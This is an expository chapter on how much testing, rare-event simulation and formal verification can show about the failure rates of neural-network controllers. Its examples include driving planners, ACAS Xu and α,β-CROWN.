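Huang and colleagues found that dangerous plans can become rarer much faster than the average error falls. They trained a 26-million-parameter network on different amounts of data and checked how many of its planned paths left the road or overlapped with another road user. The figures are relative to the smallest dataset.

| Training recordings | Average distance from human path | Paths leaving the road | Paths with a collision |
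|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 21 million | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 120 million | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With 55 times the data, the average distance halved and collisions fell fivefold, so judging progress by distance alone would have understated the improvement. But most of the drop in collisions came early. Between 21 million and 120 million recordings, the collision rate fell with an exponent of only about 0.18. At that rate, another tenfold cut would take some 320,000 times the data. The collisions were also open-loop, meaning that they were between a planned path and road users who could not react to it.

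The two measures can move in opposite directions. When the team enlarged the network from 94 million to 163 million parameters, the average distance rose slightly while collisions fell by 8%. Cruise had a version with 8 million parameters drive a real car in dense city traffic, but the paper gives only examples of its driving and no failure rate.

Large networks still have failure rates of several percent in the newest closed-loop tests. *DriveFoundry* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter network from Xiaomi that drove 1,607 simulated scenarios. It left the road in 9.8% of them and had an at-fault rate of 5.4%, both lower than for a rival with 34 billion parameters. Test scenarios are harder than ordinary driving, so these percentages can't be converted into crashes per hour, but they do show that a larger network isn't necessarily safer when the design and training differ.

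Very rare failures barely affect a network's average error. If NVIDIA's network planned a deadly path, 20 metres from the right one, in one scene out of a million, correcting every such path would lower its average error of 0.91 metres by only 0.00002 metres.

Counting near misses instead of accidents would provide more data, but *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which proposes a mathematical definition of safe driving, warns that near misses probably don't predict accidents in the difficult rare cases. For example, a car that brakes late for other cars will have many near misses before it hits one, but a car that doesn't recognise a road worker's sign may have no near misses before an accident.

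The recordings contain few fatal crashes to learn from or test on. At the American rate of about one death per 3.3 million hours of driving, drivers would cause an average of 0.14 deaths in the 447,000 hours that Waymo used for training. NVIDIA set aside 2% of its data, or about 170 hours, for testing. Human drivers would have to drive about 19,000 times that long to cause an average of one death.

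## What testing can show about rare failures

Engineers can test a finished controller by running it in closed loop and counting its failures. When failures are as rare as aviation rules require, or even as rare as road deaths, most tests end before a failure occurs. Engineers have therefore worked out how much they can conclude from a failure-free test, and have looked for ways to make rare failures appear sooner.

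### How long a test must run without a failure

Suppose a controller fails with probability p in each hour of operation, independently of every other hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If a controller's failures occur independently at a constant rate of p per hour, its chance of running for n hours without a failure is e^(−pn). This chance falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3. If a controller runs for 3/p hours without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below p, because a controller with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. The same rule works for failures per mile, flight or scene. For 99% confidence, the controller must run for about 4.6/p hours without a failure.

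Showing by testing that a controller meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one machine. Kalra and Paddock (2016) made a similar calculation for road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, using the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

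Good controllers can easily fail this test. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. If one person dies, the required distance rises to 4.7/p, or about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars must drive to measure a failure rate to within 20%, and how far they must drive to show that a car that is 20% safer than human drivers is in fact safer. The last row of the table assumes the test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

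| Aim of the test, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a 20% safer car is safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Crashes and injuries happen often enough on the road to measure how common they are. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, and Waymo's cars have since driven more than a hundred times as far without a driver. Deaths are much harder to measure because they are rarer. A low crash rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, because the situations that cause minor crashes may differ from those that cause deaths.

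### Larger fleets and faster simulators

Testing more machines at once shortens the wait. A million cars running the same software day and night would accumulate 3 billion hours in about four months. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) objects that RAND assumed a fleet of only 100 cars, which would take 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. He calculates that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover that distance in 14 years.

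But a fleet that large would already be in public use, whereas Kalra and Paddock were asking what companies could demonstrate before release. The 14 years also count as a single test only if the cars, their software and the traffic stay the same throughout. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher whose earlier message Jones was answering, agrees that this assumption is normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful for identifying claims that the mileage couldn't support even if the assumption held.

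Simulation is another way to save time, but in the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) doubted that it could save enough. They assumed that each input takes a tenth of a second to test. A flight controller receives about ten inputs a second, so testing would be no faster than real flight.

Computer simulation has since removed much of that obstacle. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues simulated 9,500 years of driving in less than ten days on one machine, and at that pace 340,000 years would take less than a year. A test that long would put a very low upper limit on the controller's failure rate in the simulator. But if the simulator leaves out a kind of event that causes one fatal failure per 10 million hours, the true failure rate is at least 10⁻⁷ per hour, however long the simulation runs.

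Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. They think confidence is then limited by how much engineers can trust the test equipment and the program that decides whether each run passed. In a driving simulator, that program must detect every dangerous outcome, including ones its designers didn't think of.

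### What a test adds to earlier evidence

Nobody puts an airliner into service on the strength of test hours alone. Engineers also have evidence from the design, from earlier products and from tests of the parts. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics to calculate how much a test should add to such evidence. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

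((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a,

where a and b represent the engineers' beliefs before the test. With no prior evidence, in the sense the authors define, this becomes t₀/(t₀ + t). The chance of surviving as long again is then exactly one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours has even odds of running for another 1,000.

Prior evidence improves the odds, but a short test barely changes them. If a = 1, the system has an even chance, as judged before the test, of surviving for time b, and t₀ failure-free hours increase that time to b + t₀. To conclude after a 1,000-hour test that a controller has an even chance of surviving a million hours, engineers would have to already believe before the test that it had an even chance of surviving 999,000 hours.

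A developer's track record gives little support for such a strong starting belief. If a development method has met its target in all n previous projects and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten successes. Even this figure assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that each earlier success was verified.

Another way to reach a low failure rate is to test, repair each fault that appears and extrapolate the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose almost 12-fold, while the estimated average time between failures rose only 3.7-fold. Expressed as a power law of testing time, the failure rate fell with an exponent of about 0.53, so reducing it another tenfold would take about 80 times as much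 testing. That estimate uses only the first and last entries in one table about one program, but it suggests that conventional software can also have a long tail of rare failures. In some large conventional systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a more favourable case, a program in which each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter. To reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, its developers would have had to remove 23 faults. Finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years of real-time testing.

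### Why retraining weakens the evidence

A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can raise the failure rate by any amount, and that the only apparent way to rule out such an increase is to run the repaired system for a long time. They had conventional programs in mind, where a repair may change a few lines. The doubt is greater for a network because retraining isn't a local repair.

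The old network's record still has some value if there are good reasons to think that the new one is no worse. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced…*, calculated how much for software in general. Let p_A be the old system's known probability of failing when it has to act, and c the engineers' confidence that the new system is at least as good. Before any tests of the new system, its expected failure probability could be as high as

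1 − (1 − p_A)c.

Suppose an emergency braking network failed once in every 10,000 uses before retraining, and engineers are 99% confident that retraining hasn't made it worse. Its expected failure probability could still be about one in 99, because the calculation allows for a worse network failing every time. If the engineers were completely confident that the new network was no worse, they could still claim only the old rate of one in 10,000.

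Testing quickly rules out the most extreme possibilities. After 1,000 failure-free tests of the new network, the same worst-case reasoning gives about 1.04 failures in 10,000. A network with no history would need about 9,600 failure-free tests to support that estimate, if its designers started with no idea of its failure rate. Old evidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, but only if the 99% confidence is justified. By the track-record formula, justifying it would take 98 earlier retrainings in a row that each made the network no worse. For very rare failures, nobody could have confirmed this without the long tests that the method is meant to avoid.

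### Several controllers that vote

Engineers often protect aircraft against hardware faults by installing three computers and using the output that the majority agree on. If three versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two will fail in the same hour only about three times in 10 billion hours. A few decades of testing could then support a claim that would otherwise require hundreds of thousands of years of testing.

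Butler and Finelli explain why this reasoning is unsafe. If the true rate of simultaneous failures were one in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal any. In an experiment they describe, 27 versions of a program each ran on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder than others. Networks trained on the same recordings are likely to fail together for the same reason.

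In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers on a China Airlines Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched down in Taipei, which disabled the automatic brakes, ground spoilers and thrust reversers. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had completed more than 8.7 million flights without this kind of failure. By the 3/p rule, that record supported a failure rate below about one in 2.9 million flights, and the Taipei failure is consistent with such a rate.

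### Making rare failures common

Almost all random testing covers situations that the controller handles well. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles (2022)* argues that the rarity of dangerous events is a basic obstacle to training as well as testing, because most driving data contain little information about them. If one scene in a million contains a dangerous event, a training batch of 1,000 scenes has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including one.

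Importance sampling reduces the problem by making dangerous scenes more common in the test and then correcting for the change. If p(x) is the probability of scene x on the road and q(x) its probability in the test, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) failures instead of one. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the general formula:

P(failure) = average of [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x) over scenes drawn from q,

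where F(x) is 1 if the controller fails in scene x and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a lane keeper fails whenever three independent conditions coincide: low sun (one scene in 100), worn lane lines (one in 100) and a temporary barrier (one in 10,000). On the road this happens once in 100 million scenes. In a simulator, engineers can give each condition a probability of one half, so that all three coincide in one scene out of eight. Each failure then has a weight of 10⁻⁸ ÷ ⅛ = 8 × 10⁻⁸. If 800 simulated scenes produce 100 failures, the estimate is

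100/800 × 8 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁸,

with a typical error of about 9%. Random testing would need more than 11 billion scenes to be as precise.

The engineers had to know which conditions to make more common, or find out by searching. If the lane keeper also fails once in 10 million scenes for an unrelated reason, such as an animal on the road, the 800 scenes will almost certainly not include that failure. The true rate would then be 11 times the estimate, and the results would not show the error.

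Test engineers can also use near failures to guide the search. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation (2018)* uses a continuous measure of safety, such as the smallest gap to another vehicle, instead of judging whether a car behaved correctly. It then estimates how often this measure falls below a limit. Engineers therefore don't have to decide, for example, whether a car was right to run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it.

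With such a measure, engineers can use multilevel splitting. They simulate many random scenes, keep the 10% that come closest to a crash, make small random changes to these and repeat. If it takes nine rounds to reach a crash, its probability is about 10⁻⁹, although the computer may have simulated only tens of thousands of scenes. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation (2026)* adapts the idea to the internal activations of language models. For driving, the method depends on the safety measure falling gradually as a scene becomes more dangerous, so it can miss accidents that come without near misses.

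### Traffic trained to cause trouble

Much of the danger in real traffic comes from other drivers. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) trained the simulated vehicles around a self-driving car to learn when to make a dangerous manoeuvre and which one to make. These vehicles drive like ordinary traffic most of the time, but at selected moments the software makes them much more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. It then corrects the estimated crash rate for how often it intervened.

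The interventions have to be rare because the correction factors multiply. If the software changed the odds by 10% at each of 300 steps, the combined factor for a single run could exceed a trillion, and a handful of runs could dominate the estimate. Changing only the few decisions that matter keeps the combined factor manageable. Feng and colleagues report that their method greatly reduces the test mileage needed without biasing the result.

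In 2023 members of the same group reported that a later version, trained only on the safety-critical moments, made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. That speed-up would cut RAND's 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000. It would then be practical to study fatal crashes before release, but only those that the traffic model can realistically produce.

### Estimating failures that nobody can find

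Importance sampling works only if it finds some failures. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, is trying to estimate the probability of failures too rare for any search to find. Wu and Hilton, who work there, tested several methods on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They chose outputs that the models produced on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, and measured the true probabilities with 4.3 billion samples. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

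Two of the methods used importance sampling, guided by how each part of the input affected the model's score for the rare output. Another method, which did not search for failures, recorded the model's final internal state on random inputs and split each state into two uncorrelated parts. It then combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counted how many would produce the rare output.

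Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling generally did best. Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods like the other approach because importance sampling probably stops working when inputs that cause failures are too hard to find.

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* illustrates how such an estimate might work. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active together, and each is active on one input in 100. Treating them as independent gives a probability of (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰, far below anything that sampling could measure. But if the features always occur together, the probability is one in 100. So the estimate depends on the same kind of independence assumption that Butler and Finelli criticised in voting programs.

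Newer work has had more success on simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling (2026)* gives a method that follows the statistics of the activations from layer to layer instead of running the network on many inputs. The method applies to networks with random weights, which lack the dependencies between features that training creates. Assessing a controller also requires an estimate for a whole drive or flight.

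### Searching for the worst case

Random tests can make very different controllers look equally safe. One set of experiments compared reinforcement-learning controllers with conventional ones on nine simulated systems, including cruise control, a chemical reactor and a wind turbine. The learned controllers did better on every measure for a steam condenser and a water tank, but often broke the wind turbine's safety limits. In lane keeping, the conventional controller never broke the safety limit, and only one of the learned controllers did as well.

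In the random cruise control tests, none of the controllers broke the limit, so the results couldn't distinguish safe controllers from those that passed by chance. A hundred random runs without a violation support only the claim that fewer than 3% of runs would fail. The experimenters concluded that they also needed falsification, in which a program searches for inputs that make a controller break its requirements.

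In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023), Cyranka, Church and Lessard carried out such a search on two standard control problems, one of which is using a motor to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. They compared a deep network with a ten-neuron network and with short, readable formulas. They used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the starting positions that led to the worst scores, then checked many of the failures with computer-assisted proofs to rule out rounding errors.

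They also changed how the simulator calculated the pendulum's movement from one moment to the next. A perfect score is zero. The averages cover runs of 200 steps, and the worst cases cover runs of 1,000.

| Controller | Average, training simulator | Average, changed simulator | Worst run found, changed simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula | −150 | −703 | −5,391 |
| Ten-neuron network | −157 | −304 | −747 |
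| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −401 |

The three controllers were almost equally good in the simulator used for training. In the changed simulator, the formula sometimes left the pendulum swinging forever, and the proof confirmed that it would never settle upright. Another formula failed even in the original simulator. Its worst score was −9,870 over 1,000 steps, almost exactly the score of a pendulum that hangs straight down the whole time.

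The deep network could also fail. In the second problem, a cart has to move back and forth to balance a pole. When Cyranka and colleagues halved the simulator's time step, the deep network averaged about 761 points in ordinary runs under one calculation method, but the search found a run that scored −396,075. The two scores are not directly comparable because that run was longer and continued after the cart had left its permitted track. Even so, the network had plainly lost control.

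These results complicate the case for replacing networks with controllers that people can understand. The simpler controllers generally had more persistent failures, and a short formula did not guarantee safe behaviour. The pattern fits Bubeck and Sellke's theory that a network may need extra parameters to be smooth. The evidence is limited because it comes from two simulated toy problems, and the short formulas were approximations, not controllers that a control engineer had designed and proved stable.

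The board game Go provides a more dramatic example of failures hidden by a high average. Programs trained specifically to beat superhuman Go networks won most of their games against them, despite being weak players by ordinary standards. Later defences were only partly successful, because newly trained opponents could still win. A Go opponent chooses every other move to cause a mistake, whereas wind and worn lane lines don't respond to a controller's weaknesses, so the Go results are more relevant to deliberate attacks on a controller than to its accident rate in ordinary use.

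### What a found failure proves

A reproducible failure disproves any claim that the controller is safe throughout the tested domain. It doesn't show how often the controller will fail in use, because a search for failures may find a situation that occurs every day or almost never. To estimate the failure rate, engineers need to know how likely that situation and others like it are. They also need to check simulated failures on the real machine, because a change in the simulator's arithmetic altered the results for the pendulum.

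A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. ESA notes that even a very large set of random simulations checks only separate points and leaves the inputs between them untested. Only a proof that covers every input in the domain can close those gaps. Random tests that reflect real use can still put an upper bound on the failure rate through the 3/p rule, but a deliberate search can't, because it doesn't select scenes as they arise in real use.

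The Alignment Research Center suggests treating the search for failures as a random process with some probability of finding one. If 300 independent searches find none, engineers can use the 3/p rule to conclude with 95% confidence that another search of the same kind has less than a 1% chance of finding a failure. They could make that result more informative by hiding known faults in copies of the controller and counting how many the search finds. If it misses most of them, the search is poor evidence of safety. Even a search that finds every planted fault may miss a kind that nobody thought to plant.

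## Proofs about the network alone

In formal verification, a program called a verifier tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated set. For a lane keeper, the set might be every offset and heading the car could have, and the property might be that the steering command stays within a limit. The verifier may prove the property, find a counterexample (an input that breaks it) or run out of time.

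A proof covers an input that occurs once in a billion hours as fully as one that occurs every second, so engineers don't need billions of hours of failure-free operation to support it. But it covers only the inputs and the property they specified. The simplest proofs concern static properties, which involve the network but not the plant.

### A lane keeper with two ReLU units

Suppose a lane keeper receives two numbers, p for how far the car is to the left of the middle of the lane and q for how far its nose points to the left. Both lie between −1 and 1. The network has two ReLU units, and positive commands steer right:

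h₁ = ReLU(2p + q + 1)

h₂ = ReLU(2p + q − 1)

command = h₁ − h₂ − 1 degrees

The sum s = 2p + q lies between −3 and 3. The command equals s when s is between −1 and 1, stays at −1 when s is lower, and stays at 1 when s is higher, so the network never steers more than 1 degree either way. A person can see this from the formulas here, but couldn't in a network with thousands of units. Engineers might want a general method that can prove this network never steers more than 1.2 degrees to the right.

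The quickest method is interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values through each layer. The first unit's input lies between −2 and 4, so h₁ lies between 0 and 4. The second unit's input lies between −4 and 2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 2. The command is therefore at most 4 − 0 − 1 = 3 degrees. This bound is correct but too loose, because it combines the largest h₁, which requires s = 3, with the smallest h₂, which requires s to be 1 or less.

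Linear bounds keep track of how both units depend on s. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the rule for a ReLU whose input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. Its output is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), and at least αz for any α between 0 and 1. For the lane keeper this means

h₁ ≤ ⅔(s + 3) and h₂ ≥ α(s − 1).

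With α = ⅔, the terms in s cancel and the command is at most 2 + ⅔ − 1, or about 1.67 degrees. The bound would be 3 degrees again if α were 0.

A bound of 1.67 degrees still doesn't prove the property. The remaining slack comes from replacing a bent function with straight lines, and the verifier can reduce it by handling positive and negative inputs to the first unit separately.

- If s + 1 is negative, h₁ is 0 and the command is at most −1 degree.
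- If s + 1 is zero or positive, h₁ is exactly s + 1. Setting α = 1 gives h₂ ≥ s − 1, so the command is at most (s + 1) − (s − 1) − 1 = 1 degree.

The command is at most 1 degree in both cases, which proves the property. Splitting the range of p at zero also works. If p is at least 0, the first unit's input can't be negative, and if p is at most 0, the second unit always outputs 0. Linear bounds then give a maximum of 1 degree for each half.

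### Branch and bound

Branch and bound repeats this process automatically. The verifier bounds the output over the whole input set, and if the bound isn't tight enough, it splits the problem in two and bounds each part. It drops the parts it has proved and splits the others again. If n units could have either sign, there may be 2ⁿ combinations to check, but a tight bound often proves a part after a few splits.

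The most successful verifier of this type is α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois. It starts with the output and works backward through the layers, replacing each ReLU with straight lines until it has a linear bound in terms of the inputs. The α stands for the slopes that the program adjusts to tighten the bound, and the β for a method of including the constraint each split places on a unit's sign. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient during training, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once.

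The program usually searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient, then tries a single bounding pass before splitting anything. For controllers with few inputs, it then splits the input ranges, often choosing the input that loosens the bound most. A camera image has thousands of pixel values, too many for this to be practical, so splitting on the signs of ReLU units usually works better.

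### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

The standard test case for verifiers is ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its original design looks up the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft computers. Engineers trained 45 networks to replace the table, which together take up less than 3 megabytes.

Each network has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its heading relative to the drone, and the two speeds. The network scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The drone follows the advice with the lowest score. It chooses among the 45 networks based on the previous advice and how soon the two aircraft will lose their vertical separation.

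In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks. Their verifier, also called Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It first allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the inconsistencies one by one. It splits the problem into two cases, based on the sign of a unit's input, only after several repairs to that unit have failed. After splits on about a tenth of the units, the bounds on the remaining units' inputs often determined all their signs.

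| Property | Proved | Refuted | Timed out | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 hours |
| Other aircraft directly ahead: never advise "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 84 | 0 | 0 | 11 hours |
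| Six properties, each of a single network | 4 | 1 | 1 | 100 hours |

The first three columns of results give numbers of networks, and the times exclude attempts that timed out. The one refutation in the last row exposed a real fault. When vertical separation was ample and the previous advice was a weak left turn, one network was supposed to repeat that advice or give "clear of conflict", but for some inputs it did neither. Simulations had already given signs of the problem, and the engineers planned to retrain the network.

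The other 35 refutations turned out to come from faults in the property. The networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice, so a drone sometimes gets advice to keep turning when the other aircraft is far away. The engineers decided this was acceptable, which meant that the property they had written did not quite match what they wanted, even though the system's inputs are just five physical measurements.

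The 166 answers took about ten days of computing. Nine years later, three verifiers each solved all 186 problems in a slightly larger version of the test, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN solved many of the problems in about two seconds each. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement.

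None of the ten properties requires the two aircraft to miss each other, and later closed-loop analysis found encounters in which the networks' advice leads to a collision.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

In the main part of the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN came first by solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. A problem counts as solved if the verifier proves the property or finds a valid counterexample. The table gives its results on some of the networks.

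| Task | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Steering an aircraft along a taxiway | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Classifying photographs, small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifying photographs, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Reading traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
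| Classifying photographs, VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove things about it. α,β-CROWN solved every problem about the largest network but left 77 of 200 problems unsolved for transformers (the design behind language models) less than a thousandth of that network's size. Some of the problems for the largest network let only one pixel vary, whereas the transformer problems let every pixel vary. The transformer set also excluded problems that simple methods could solve, so the solve rates aren't directly comparable.

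The same function can also be easy or hard to verify depending on the network that computes it. For another part of the contest, researchers rewrote existing networks so that more units could have either sign. The new networks gave the same outputs as the originals but were harder to verify. An engineer may therefore be able to make a controller easier to verify without changing what it does.

In the traffic sign tests, each pixel value could change by up to a set limit, which ranged from 1 to 15 units depending on the test. In 36 of the 45 tests, α,β-CROWN found a change within the limit that made the network read the sign differently. No verifier proved any sign safe from such changes. Two of the three networks read more than 95% of ordinary German test signs correctly, so high accuracy on ordinary signs was little evidence that a network could withstand these changes.

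### Why verification is hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known algorithm finds one quickly for every network. An algorithm that did would also solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have no fast general solution.

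The proof turns a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to find values for the variables that make every clause true. Let each variable be an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and write "not C" as 1 − C. A clause whose three terms are a, b and c becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. For a formula with n clauses, the sum of these outputs reaches n only if every clause is true. A few extra ReLU units force each input to be close to 0 or 1. A verifier that can tell whether the network's output ever reaches n has therefore solved the formula.

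*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer, where proving an upper limit on a single output is coNP-hard. (Problems in coNP ask for proof that no solution exists, here that no counterexample does.) *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that engineers can't, in general, rely on a little randomness in the weights to remove the hard cases for exact verification.

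In the worst case, verification time may grow in proportion to 2ⁿ for n undecided units, so doubling the number of units squares the number of combinations. But NP-completeness doesn't mean that the networks engineers train are hard to verify. The 300 units of an ACAS Xu network have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of signs, yet verifiers now finish in seconds. The contest also included 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them. In practice, though, nobody can guarantee in advance that a proof will finish, and a retrained controller might take much longer to verify than the version it replaces.

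Some theorists went beyond NP-completeness and derived a minimum time for verification. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) examines how long it takes to decide whether a network with d inputs and ℓ layers can produce a positive output. A known method takes about N^((ℓ−1)d) time, where N is the length of the network's description. The paper proved that no method can have an exponent that grows more slowly than (ℓ + d)² if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This hypothesis states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables.

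The hypothesis turned out to be false. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Computational Complexity*, reported OpenAI's refutation on 28 October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation and includes a computer-checked version of the proof. The minimum time for verification is therefore no longer supported, although nobody has found a faster method. The NP-completeness and coNP-hardness results do not depend on the hypothesis, so they still hold.

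The refutation doesn't make verifiers faster either. Aaronson (2026) puts the running time of OpenAI's algorithm at roughly e^(n/√log n) for n variables, which is only slightly better than exponential. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

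### Training networks that are easier to verify

Engineers can also train the network to be easier to verify. In certified training, the program computes bounds on the outputs over a small set of inputs around each training example, often with the interval method, and penalises the network if the worst output within those bounds would be wrong. Training then favours weights for which even a crude method gives tight bounds.

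The penalty applies to the computed bounds rather than the network's true worst case, so training also discourages functions that are safe but hard to bound, which reduces accuracy. Kaulen, one of the contest's organisers, used a recent method of this kind to train networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these correctly. He then gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per image to prove that no allowed change to the pixels would alter a correct answer.

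| Largest change in each pixel | Network | Correct | Correct and proved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 of full range | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 of full range | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 of full range | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 of full range | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Protecting against changes of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, reduced accuracy far more than protecting against changes of 2/255. With the smaller changes, widening the network made it more accurate but reduced the share of images with a proof. If every unresolved case had ended in a proof, the wide network's share would have been 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the narrower one. So the wide network may be more robust, but the verifier could not prove it in time.

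Even the best result leaves a third of the images without a proof, or about half a nine of proven reliability. The shortfall is probably smaller for a lane keeper with four measured inputs, because small changes in its inputs change the correct command only slightly. Image classification has sharp boundaries between categories, and a proof fails for any image too close to one.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

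Most proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but the computer in the car rounds after every operation. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ comes out as 0, while 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) comes out as 1.

A margin between the proven maximum and the safety limit is usually enough to absorb small rounding errors. Rounding might push the toy lane keeper's command slightly above its proven maximum of 1 degree, which would break a limit of exactly 1 degree but not one of 1.2 degrees. Engineers still need to bound the rounding error in the deployed network to know that the margin is large enough. If they compress the weights to 8 bits after the proof, the result is a different network, so they need a new proof or a bound on how far the two networks' outputs can differ.

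Verifiers also round numbers. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one in a million. Katz and colleagues say that these checks increased their confidence in the results but didn't guarantee them. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 contest, can account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

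To handle borderline cases, the contest organisers now run the network on each proposed counterexample and accept it as a refutation only if the computed output violates the property with no tolerance applied. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that proposed the counterexample isn't penalised, but it doesn't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the answer in such cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

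Ordinary programming mistakes are a larger concern. In the main part of the contest, α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, gave 94. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported only 123. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the test was unlikely to expose a false one because the designers had removed most images with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten invalid answers on other problems.

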